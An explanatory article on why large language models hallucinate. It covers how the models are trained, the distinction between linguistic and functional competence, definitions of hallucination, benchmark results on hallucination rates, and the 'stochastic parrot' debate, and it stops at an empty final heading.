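# Why large language models hallucinate, and how their output differs from formal reasoning and knowledge of the world

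## How a language model is made, and the claim that it writes without thinking

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word is, adds one of them to the passage, and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. A chatbot may give a wrong birthday or misreport a court ruling in the same tone it uses for true statements. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

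One popular explanation for why chatbots state falsehoods is that they assemble answers from the statistics of their training text, without thinking, logic, knowledge of the world or understanding of people. This explanation combines a description of the engineering with several claims about minds. The description is mostly undisputed, and the claims about minds rely heavily on it.

### From a question to an answer

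Language models read text in tokens rather than letter by letter or word by word. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list of many thousands. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

A neural network turns input into output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. OLMo-2 7B, the open model that Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) studied in *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations*, is small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters in 32 layers. Each layer represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. As these lists pass through the layers, they take in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network turns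 the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 and "Sydney" 0.25, with the remaining 0.15 spread thinly over all other tokens. (The figures are invented, and each city is treated as one token.) The software could always choose the most likely token, but it usually samples, which means it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. About one run in four would then produce "Sydney". Many systems also have a temperature setting, which widens or narrows the differences between the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them so they add up to 1, which makes "Canberra" nearly 6 times as likely as "Sydney" instead of 2.4 times.

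The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. This loop never deletes an earlier token, so once "Sydney" has been added, the network calculates the next probabilities for a text that already names Sydney.

### Pretraining

The probabilities come from training, which begins with pretraining. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and, at every position, adjust the parameters to make the token that came next slightly more probable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, lists the sources of its training data as the public internet, partner organisations, and material from users and human trainers.

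Kalai and colleagues write the goal of pretraining as a quantity to make as small as possible, the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of real text, and p̂(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text x. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the penalty at each token is −log(the probability the model gave to the token that came next), and training lowers the total penalty.

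In the Australian example, if the training page continues with "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, the penalty would have been about 0.11, so training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. If the page was instead written by somebody who believed that the capital was Sydney, and continues with "Sydney", the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and the same procedure raises the probability of "Sydney".

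Over many pages the two pushes balance. If three pages in four continue with "Canberra" and one in four with "Sydney", and nothing earlier in the text helps to tell them apart, the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.56, when the model's probabilities are exactly 0.75 and 0.25. A model that put 0.99 on the correct answer and 0.01 on Sydney would have a much higher average penalty, about 1.16. The loss measures fit to the text, so true answers lower it only to the extent that the text is true. An important qualification is that the network conditions on everything earlier in the passage, so it can lower its loss by picking up signs that one page is an encyclopaedia entry and another a careless forum post.

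### Post-training and reasoning traces

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce another question instead of an answer, because that may be the most likely continuation on a web page. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers can show it example conversations and apply the same next-token loss to the replies. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model until its answers score well with that second model. For problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, they let the model make many attempts and adjust its parameters to make the successful ones more probable.

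The last two methods no longer optimise the cross-entropy loss, so post-trained models may depart from it, as Kalai and colleagues note. A chatbot's probabilities are therefore not simply estimates of how web text would continue. The basic approach has lasted, though, and in its 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI still lists pretraining and reinforcement learning among its main investments.

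Reinforcement learning has also produced models that write at length before they answer. This intermediate text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model generates it in the same loop as any other text, adding each token to the input, so later tokens can depend on results it has already written down. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. When DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, it gave "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the name, checked each letter and answered 1. (The printed trace omits an E, but this does not affect the number of Ds.) Spelling out the word helps because the model receives text in pieces such as EEP, rather than letter by letter. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as "trained to think before they answer", whereas the popular explanation says that language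 models write without thinking.

### Two kinds of competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) proposes separating language ability from the ability to think. When people treat the two as one ability, they wrongly assume that a system that is good at language must also be good at thought, and that a system that reasons badly must be a poor model of language.

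Formal linguistic competence is command of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. Ivanova's (2023) lecture slides, *Dissociating Formal and Functional Linguistic Competence in Large Language Models*, show the difference with two examples. The first, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", requires the writer to make the verb agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". The second is a story in which six birds sit on a tree, three fly away and one comes back. Finishing it requires working out that there are now four birds, and knowing grammar doesn't help with that.

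Mahowald and colleagues found the models' record on the formal side impressive. Much of their evidence comes from minimal pairs, in which a model passes if it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. On BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs in English, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86%, against 89% for people. Models also show some sensitivity to rare patterns, such as the one in "surprising though I know it may be", which turned up only 58 times in a corpus of seven billion sentences. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only repeat common strings of words.

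The paper includes four capacities under functional competence. For each, it gives evidence that the human brain handles that capacity outside its language areas, and assesses how well models were doing at the time.

| Capacity | What it covers | Evidence from people | Models in the 2024 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | Logic, mathematics, computational thinking, new problems | It engages the "multiple demand" network; the greater the damage there, the lower the scores on tests of fluid intelligence | GPT-4 did well at arithmetic with small numbers and badly with large ones |
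| World knowledge | Facts and common sense about objects, people, events and ideas | People with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when shown pictures | False statements; answers that changed with the wording of the question |
| Situation modelling | Keeping track of people, things and events through a story or conversation | The "default" network follows stories both with and without words | Slips such as describing the dog of a man who has no dog |
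| Social reasoning | Inferring what a speaker means, believes or wants | The "theory of mind" network responds when people infer mental states, with or without language | Strong on metaphor, weaker on sarcasm; simple controls overturned a claim of success on theory-of-mind tests |

The overall verdict was that functional competence "remains spotty", but the models under review were of the generation of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The preprint appeared in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and the journal version (2024) followed in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. By March 2025, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) wrote in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that intensive post-training had markedly improved reasoning, though they still saw a clear gap between the two kinds of competence. The findings on arithmetic failures are now the most outdated.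 OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

Mahowald and colleagues also did not claim that a system that learns from text could never acquire functional competence. People learn much of what they know through language, and children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) goes further, observing that models start with no capacity for pragmatic inference (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) and acquire some of it by learning to produce language, although researchers had regarded that capacity as a precondition for learning language.

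### What the brain evidence supports

The distinction rests on a claim about people, and most of the evidence for it comes from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity while a person does a task. A set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds reliably when people hear, read or produce sentences. According to Mahowald and colleagues, these areas do not respond in that way when the same people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code, listen to music or consider what somebody else is thinking.

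Brain scans show which areas are active during a task but not whether the task requires them, so researchers also study people with brain damage. People with global aphasia have lost almost all ability to produce or understand language. Mahowald and colleagues describe people with severe aphasia who could still play chess, do sums, reason about cause and effect and manage complicated social situations. Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, examined two people with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R. Neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 of 60 pictures and P.R. named 2. The researchers concluded that interpreting events without words does not require the language network, even though the network is active when healthy people do it.

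The evidence from other patients is more mixed. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) covers a much larger group. One of the tests they took was a card-sorting test in which the person has to discover an unstated rule. About 70% of the patients sorted at least two of the six categories, but none of those with a severe loss of comprehension did. Many patients whose main trouble was grammar did well.

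S.A. and P.R. fit this pattern better than one might expect, because both still scored well at matching words to pictures and at matching synonyms. The evidence that reasoning survives the loss of grammar therefore looks strong, but there is weaker evidence that it survives the loss of word meaning, which Mahowald and colleagues count as part of formal competence. A correlation across patients cannot settle whether reasoning depends on word meaning, since a stroke large enough to destroy comprehension may well also destroy neighbouring tissue with other functions. Hanna and colleagues add that the idea of a self-contained language network has critics. Murphy and Woolnough object to its reliance on fMRI, and Forkel and Hagoort question whether formal and functional language use should be separated at all.

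Even if the split holds in people, models might be organised differently. Hanna and colleagues looked for it inside five models, using five formal and five functional tasks. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can maintain the model's performance when the researchers replace the activity everywhere else with activity from a misleading input. If models had a language network like the brain's, circuits for different formal tasks should share many components. Instead, they overlapped little, and hardly more with each other than with circuits for functional tasks. A second measure gave some support for the split, because a circuit for one formal task could perform other formal tasks better than functional ones. The separation in models is therefore partial at best, and it shows more in what circuits can do than in which components they use.

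### Watching a model learn to write

Researchers can also distinguish the two competences by saving copies of a model during training and testing each one. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier did this with ten copies of OLMo-2 7B, the first saved after one billion tokens of training and the last after about four trillion. They were mainly studying the brain, and used each copy's internal activity to predict fMRI recordings of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. They asked when in training the predictions became better for the left hemisphere than for the right. To interpret the answer, they also tested what each copy could do, and those results bear directly on the distinction between the two competences.

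They gave each copy short openings such as "Are you" and "Once upon", let it continue the text, and had a separate model grade every sentence for grammatical acceptability. The scores rose abruptly between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Performance on grammatical minimal pairs and the brain's left-right difference jumped at about the same point. Scores on school mathematics, science questions and common-sense tests followed different paths and kept improving long afterwards. The same broad pattern appeared in French and Chinese, and in two models from another family, Pythia, for which the functional tests were arithmetic and bracket matching.

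Samples in the preprint of the study (February 2026) show the change. After one billion tokens, the model continues its opening with "Are you is you your" and a string of prepositions. After 30 billion, it writes "Are you using the new Google Mail?" and begins an orderly step-by-step guide. The model's prose was already well formed by 13 billion tokens, about a third of one per cent of the way through its main pretraining. Most of its gains on knowledge and reasoning tests came later.

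For part of its training, then, a model writes grammatical English but knows very little. It is less certain that grammar and reasoning differ in kind, because a model will pass a harder test later, whatever the test measures. In one of the study's own tasks, for example, the model learned to tell balanced sequences of brackets from scrambled ones well before it mastered grammar, although the task contains no language. The study suggests that the model may have used a shortcut, perhaps by spotting telltale pairs of neighbouring brackets left by the scrambling. It also cautions against assuming that grammar alone drives the match with the brain, since earlier work found that changing the meaning of sentences disturbed the match more than changing their form.

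### The claim as an argument

People usually draw the distinction in public debate without its dates and qualifications. In an essay for The Verge, reported on by Futurism, Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, argues that language is not the same as intelligence and that language models therefore cannot become intelligent. The idea has also reached the courts. In *Jarrus v. Governor*, decided in December 2025, Judge F. Kay Behm of the federal district court in eastern Michigan fined a man and his mother $300 each over three citations generated by AI. The cases were real, but the filing overstated what they had decided. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) reports that the judge did not treat this as a slip in legal reasoning, since a language model, in the judge's view, does not reason as a litigant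 must and is "just piecing together a plausible-looking sentence" that may or may not be true.

Set out in steps, the popular claim runs as follows.

1. A model's output comes from the statistics of its training text, and not from thought. (The nickname "stochastic parrot" compresses this step into two words.)
2. Models lack formal reasoning: they do not derive conclusions by rules that guarantee a true conclusion from true premises.
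3. They lack knowledge of the world.
4. They lack social reasoning, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and mean.
5. Hence they hallucinate.

The "hence" can stand for two inferences. Mahowald and colleagues make the shorter one, which needs little more than the training objective. They find false statements unsurprising in a system that learned to produce plausible continuations without reference to whether the claims are correct. The longer inference starts from the missing capacities. A writer who could not follow an argument, had no facts to check a sentence against and had no sense of what the reader was relying on would have no way to notice that the sentence was false.

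## What counts as a hallucination and how often current models produce one

The most useful definition of a hallucination here is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it is working from. Whether missing logic, facts or social sense explains hallucination depends partly on which outputs the word covers.

A hallucination must be plausible, which excludes gibberish such as the strings of prepositions that OLMo-2 7B wrote at the start of its training. It must be false or unsupported, which excludes true, well-supported statements, however the model arrived at them. It must also be presented as fact, which excludes fiction and openly labelled guesses. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a hallucination, while "It may be Sydney, but I'm not sure" is a wrong guess that the model has labelled as uncertain.

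### Wrong about the source and wrong about the world

Researchers call an output that contradicts text in the prompt an intrinsic hallucination. An example is a summary that says a drug trial had 210 patients when the report the user pasted in says 120. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is also intrinsic, because the whole word is in the question. If a user asks when a minor politician was born and provides no document, a wrong date is usually called an extrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the world or the training data.

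A summary can also be unfaithful to a document without being wrong about the facts, as when it adds a true detail that the document never mentions. It can also be faithful but wrong, if it repeats the document's mistake. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study of unfaithful summaries. Over a year, researchers collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. Six of the models systematically exaggerated the texts' claims, and asking the chatbots for more accuracy made the exaggeration more frequent. For example, "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective", which may well be true, but a single trial does not establish it.

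Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* describes a falsehood that matched its sources. Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues put out bogus preprints about a disease they had made up, with obvious clues such as funding from the "Galactic Triad" and thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots later described the disease as real, and some scientists cited the preprints. The chatbots' claims were false but agreed with documents they had drawn on. The usual definition of an extrinsic hallucination treats "the world" and "the training data" as one standard, but in this case the two conflict.

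Measuring hallucination therefore requires choosing a standard. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as an ungrounded output, one that neither the knowledge stored in the model's parameters nor the documents in its context support. By this definition, repeating an outdated figure from the training data is not a hallucination, but outsiders can rarely check what that data contained. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead compares answers with authoritative publications. This standard is easier to check and closer to what users care about, but it counts a model as wrong even when the model accurately repeats an error from its training data.

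Another option is to specify a reference world in advance and check the model's output against it, as *HalluWorld* (2026) does. The researchers selected the 12 hardest combinations of level and text format in its grid tests, on which at least five models had hallucinated at least 20% of the time. On these combinations, OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

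### Four hard cases

Requested fiction is the easiest case to classify. If a user asks for a short story and the model invents a village, the village isn't a hallucination, because the model hasn't presented it as fact. If the user later asks whether the village exists and the model says yes, that answer is a hallucination.

A question can also contain a false premise. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so a model asked in which year she won her third should correct the user. If it answers "1921", that is a hallucination, even though the user introduced the mistake. Fan and colleagues tested something similar by asking models about artworks and research papers that did not exist, and about obscure real ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title usually has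 no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure real one has just enough for a model to attempt a guess.

Lucky guesses are harder to classify. A model that picks a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts. That answer is true, so it is not a hallucination under the definition above, although the model produced it in the same way as the 364 wrong ones. A test that compares answers with a key will mark it correct. A test of grounding may not. Under the rules of *HalluHard*, a true claim fails if its cited source does not support it. Neither treatment is obviously wrong. There may be no way to tell knowledge from luck in a single answer, but over many answers a model that guesses will be right only about as often as chance predicts.

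Finally, a model may credit a real paper to the wrong author. This is a hallucination, since the statement is false, plausible and presented as fact, but it is milder than inventing the paper, because a reader can look up the title and correct the name. It may also have a distinct cause, in which the model recognises the name of the paper or person and answers even though it lacks the other details. Fan and colleagues separate checking that the cited work exists and its details are right, which would catch a wrong author, from checking that the work supports the claim. Only the second check would catch the mistake in one of their examples. A model correctly cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

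### Error, lying, confabulation and bullshit

People disagree about whether every confident mistake is a hallucination. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors, such as "1+1=3", and failures of a search tool to find the right document. The broader definition includes a wrong total if it looks plausible and the model states it as fact. Someone who relies on the total is misled either way, but the distinction helps developers choose a fix, since a calculator can correct bad arithmetic but can't supply a birthday the model doesn't know.

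Lying is easier to distinguish from hallucination. A liar says something they believe is false to make someone else believe it. A false output alone isn't evidence of that belief or aim. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday, for example, has no true date to conceal. Calling a model's statement a lie would require evidence that the model had information to the contrary and that misleading the user served some goal.

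The word "hallucination" is a poor fit because in medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a chatbot answering a written question is not perceiving anything. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the term for what happens when certain patients with memory damage fill gaps in their recollection. A patient asked about yesterday may describe a day at an office they left years ago and sincerely believe it. Language models also fill gaps fluently with no intention to deceive, but the cause is different. Confabulation is a symptom of damage to a memory that used to work, whereas an undamaged language model produces true and false answers by the same procedure. Patients' false memories also tend to concern their own lives, while a model's errors can concern anything.

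Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit*, proposed "bullshit" as an alternative term. They take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who does not care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. Hicks and colleagues call ChatGPT's output at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, whereas "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading soft bullshit*, they object to "hallucination" because it implies that the machine has misperceived something it was trying to report, while they think such systems "are not trying to convey information at all". They also think the word leads people to overestimate the systems and to expect fixes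 for inaccuracy that may not exist.

This describes the pretraining objective well, since that objective rewards a match with the text whether or not the text is true. The problem with replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" is that "bullshit" would also cover correct answers. If "Sydney" is bullshit because of how the model produced it, so is "Canberra", and people would still need a word for wrong answers.

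The claim that models are indifferent to the truth is also weaker after post-training. Developers reward many models for answers that pass a check, and some models now decline most of the questions they cannot answer correctly. A defender of Hicks and colleagues could reply that responding to a reward is not the same as caring about the truth. That may be right, but error rates cannot settle what counts as caring. The practical claim that accuracy problems may have no solution is easier to test, and falling hallucination rates count against it.

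Chatbot errors can be described without using mental terms. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots work by detecting probabilistic patterns in their training data, which makes them vulnerable to factual mistakes. "Factual mistake" is clearer than the other terms, but it leaves out unfaithful summaries that happen to be true. "Hallucination" is already established, and using it doesn't commit anyone to the view that a model perceives things.

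### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

AA-Omniscience is a factual recall test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version, released in November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models get no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

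A second model then sorts each answer into one of four groups. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model isn't certain without checking a reliable table counts as not attempted.

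If a model gets c questions right and i wrong out of n, the three main scores are:

accuracy = c / n

hallucination rate = i / (n − c)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / n

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. It leaves out every question the model got right, so it is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so abstaining does not lower the score.

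Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67, on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model answered about 12% wrongly (79 − 67). It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is therefore about 57% (12 ÷ 21). Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

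A model with the best overall score therefore gives a wrong answer more often than not when it lacks the right one. The three lowest hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis names are 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with about 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name. A model with very little knowledge can still have a low rate if it nearly always abstains.

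The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical small model that abstains on most questions and with two models from the first version of the test. Some figures are calculated from the published percentages. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
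| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | 13% |
| Invented small model | 5% | 8% | 87% | 8% | −3 | 62% |
| GPT-5, high effort (v1) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (v1) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 | 58% |

The invented model has by far the lowest hallucination rate, yet more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. Fable 5.2 has a rate seven times as high, but its answers are much more reliable. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last column. The hallucination rate is more useful for judging whether a model will decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge, for instance so that it can run a search instead.

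Jackson and colleagues point out that the index has its own weakness. A program that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. No real model came close to refusing everything. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. The top score is now 67, so a score of 0 would compare much less favorably.

Models improved a lot over the year. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best index was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the best accuracy was 39%. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so a direct comparison probably understates the improvement. Developers may have trained on the 600 questions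 that the company published at launch, but the results give little sign of this. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 were almost perfectly correlated, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower.

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong, because the test questions are deliberately hard and most people use chatbots that can search the web.

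### Longer conversations, with and without web search

Fan and colleagues designed *HalluHard* to be closer to real use. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the models must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge splits the answers into separate claims, finds the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the claim fails either of the two checks described earlier, on the reference and on its content.

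The table gives the average rate across the four subjects. Its figures for the two kinds of failure cover only research questions, and a single claim can fail both checks.

| Model | Average hallucination rate | Bad reference (research) | Content not supported (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
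| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references, but it was less effective at making the models' claims match what the sources contained. This may be partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Two models did slightly worse in some areas with search than without it: GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases (35.6% with search, 33.5% without) and Opus 4.5 on programming (29.0% with search, 25.7% without).

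Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer also reappeared later in the conversation, which fits how models work, since each new answer depends on all the text before it. In programming conversations, unlike the others, hallucinations became less common in later turns. Requests there tended to go from broad to narrow, such as fixing a single function, which left less room for invention.

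The average rates combine two different units, because Fan and colleagues counted whole responses with at least one invented package or function for programming, but individual claims for the other subjects. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with the human verdict on content 87.9% of the time, while the two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Such errors could produce a gap of two or three points, but the gap between 60% and 30% is far too large to come from them. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

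The choice of questions matters even more. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family had hallucination rates as low as about 1% without web search on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On the *HalluHard* questions, GPT-5 had a rate of 71.8%. Chatbots have no single hallucination rate, because the rate depends on how obscure the subject is and how much detail the answer has to support.

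### Public chatbots and the people who read them

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested public chatbots rather than the developer interfaces that benchmarks of this kind usually use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its 2026 benchmark, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then scored the repeated answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

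Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses were presenting old figures or policies as current and describing rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Unlike an invented birthday, an outdated figure may not count as a hallucination under the grounding definition, because the training data supported it, but it can still cause someone to miss out on a benefit. Repeated questioning also showed that a chatbot could give materially different answers to the same question on different days, which a single test would miss.

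The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it is better evidence of the types of error than of their frequency, and its finding on misinformation may not extend to newer rumours. In a separate analysis published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation, even after Full Fact had published articles on the claims.

Readers often have trouble noticing hallucinations. In a 2026 experiment, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared people's ratings of an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information with their ratings of a curt one that gave correct answers. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that people rated the two equally highly. This does not show that people missed the errors, because the chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, and people may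 have lowered the eloquent chatbot's rating for its mistakes but raised it for its manner. Still, eloquence made up for the difference in accuracy, which is a reason for caution about using people's ratings to judge or train a chatbot.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), written for Penn State University, reports similar findings by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. People tend to assume that machines lack intuition and judgement, but they held this against a chatbot less the more conversational it was, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". A website for verifying the chatbot's claims helped make people more sceptical.

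## Whether answers drawn from training statistics can involve thinking

It is largely true that a model's answer comes from the statistics of its training text. The first step of the popular claim is that the answer therefore cannot come from thinking. That conclusion needs an argument, and the best-known one comes from two papers that the linguist Emily Bender wrote with different co-authors before ChatGPT existed.

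### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is the part of a language that anyone can see or hear, such as marks on a page. Meaning links form to something outside language, above all to what the speaker is trying to get across. On this definition, a reader understands a sentence by working out the speaker's intent from the words. Pretraining text contains the words without the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on such text has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Their claim is about what is possible in principle, which implies that more text or a larger network would not help.

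In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages are about, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually it starts posing as one of the two people. It handles small talk well, but then the other person needs to fend off a bear and asks how to build a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has come across no similar exchange, so it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that it never understood the messages, and that the earlier chat made sense only because the person receiving it assumed it had meaning.

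*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to the large models of the time, such as GPT-3. Its argument has four main steps.

1. When people communicate, each side works out what the other believes and intends, relying on knowledge that they share.
2. A language model's training data is only form, and it never included sharing thoughts with a listener.
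3. The model's output therefore rests on no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind.
4. Readers find the output coherent because they interpret it as they would a person's words, and so supply the meaning themselves.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" concludes that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". One of its examples is GPT-3's reply to a question about the name of a Russian mercenary group. The model named the group, then wrote further questions and answered them, including a detailed biography of the group's leader. The result reads like a briefing, though it was produced without any intent to inform. The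 paper also discounts high scores on tests of language understanding, because other researchers had shown that models exploited accidental cues in the questions.

The phrase has since become a stock description of chatbots. *Theories of grammar and language acquisition*, a chapter of an open textbook, presents the definition to students as a plain account of how chatbots produce language. One of the original authors, quoted on the page of the forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, explains that models reuse small spans of text that are probable in the context and are not designed for verbatim playback, which is what some people take "parrot" to mean. The post itself treats the critique as refuted on some readings and still valid on others. That seems right, because "without any reference to meaning" can be a claim about the training data, the network's internal workings or consciousness.

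### What the training data does not settle

The link between the second and third steps is the weakest because it moves from what the training data contained to what the trained network contains. The training objective scores only the network's predictions, not how it arrives at them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares this with evolution, in which simple principles produce intricate results. Natural selection, for example, produced eyes by favouring whatever leaves more offspring.

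Language models write one word at a time, but this doesn't show whether they think, because almost any process could produce output in that form. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) criticize the octopus test in *The Singleton Fallacy*. A person with no expertise in fighting bears might send an equally useless answer, and the octopus could have replied "I'm sorry I have no idea", which would have been meaningful. The test therefore fails to separate a lack of experience with bears from a lack of access to anything except text. A defender who replies that even a hopeless bear fighter knows what a bear is would be assuming what the test was supposed to prove, that nobody could learn this from text.

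They also think that the debate treats understanding as a single thing. They distinguish between grasping how words fit together, connecting words to things in the world, and interpreting other people's intentions. In 2021 they credited language models with only the first. They therefore replied to Bender and Koller only that models understood language in one sense, and that no argument had shown that text could never give them more than that.

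The second step is also dated, because post-training now adds signals other than text to imitate, such as which answer a person preferred or whether a solution was correct. These signals provide much less information about the world than living among bears would, but they depend on more than which words follow which.

### What plain word statistics cannot do

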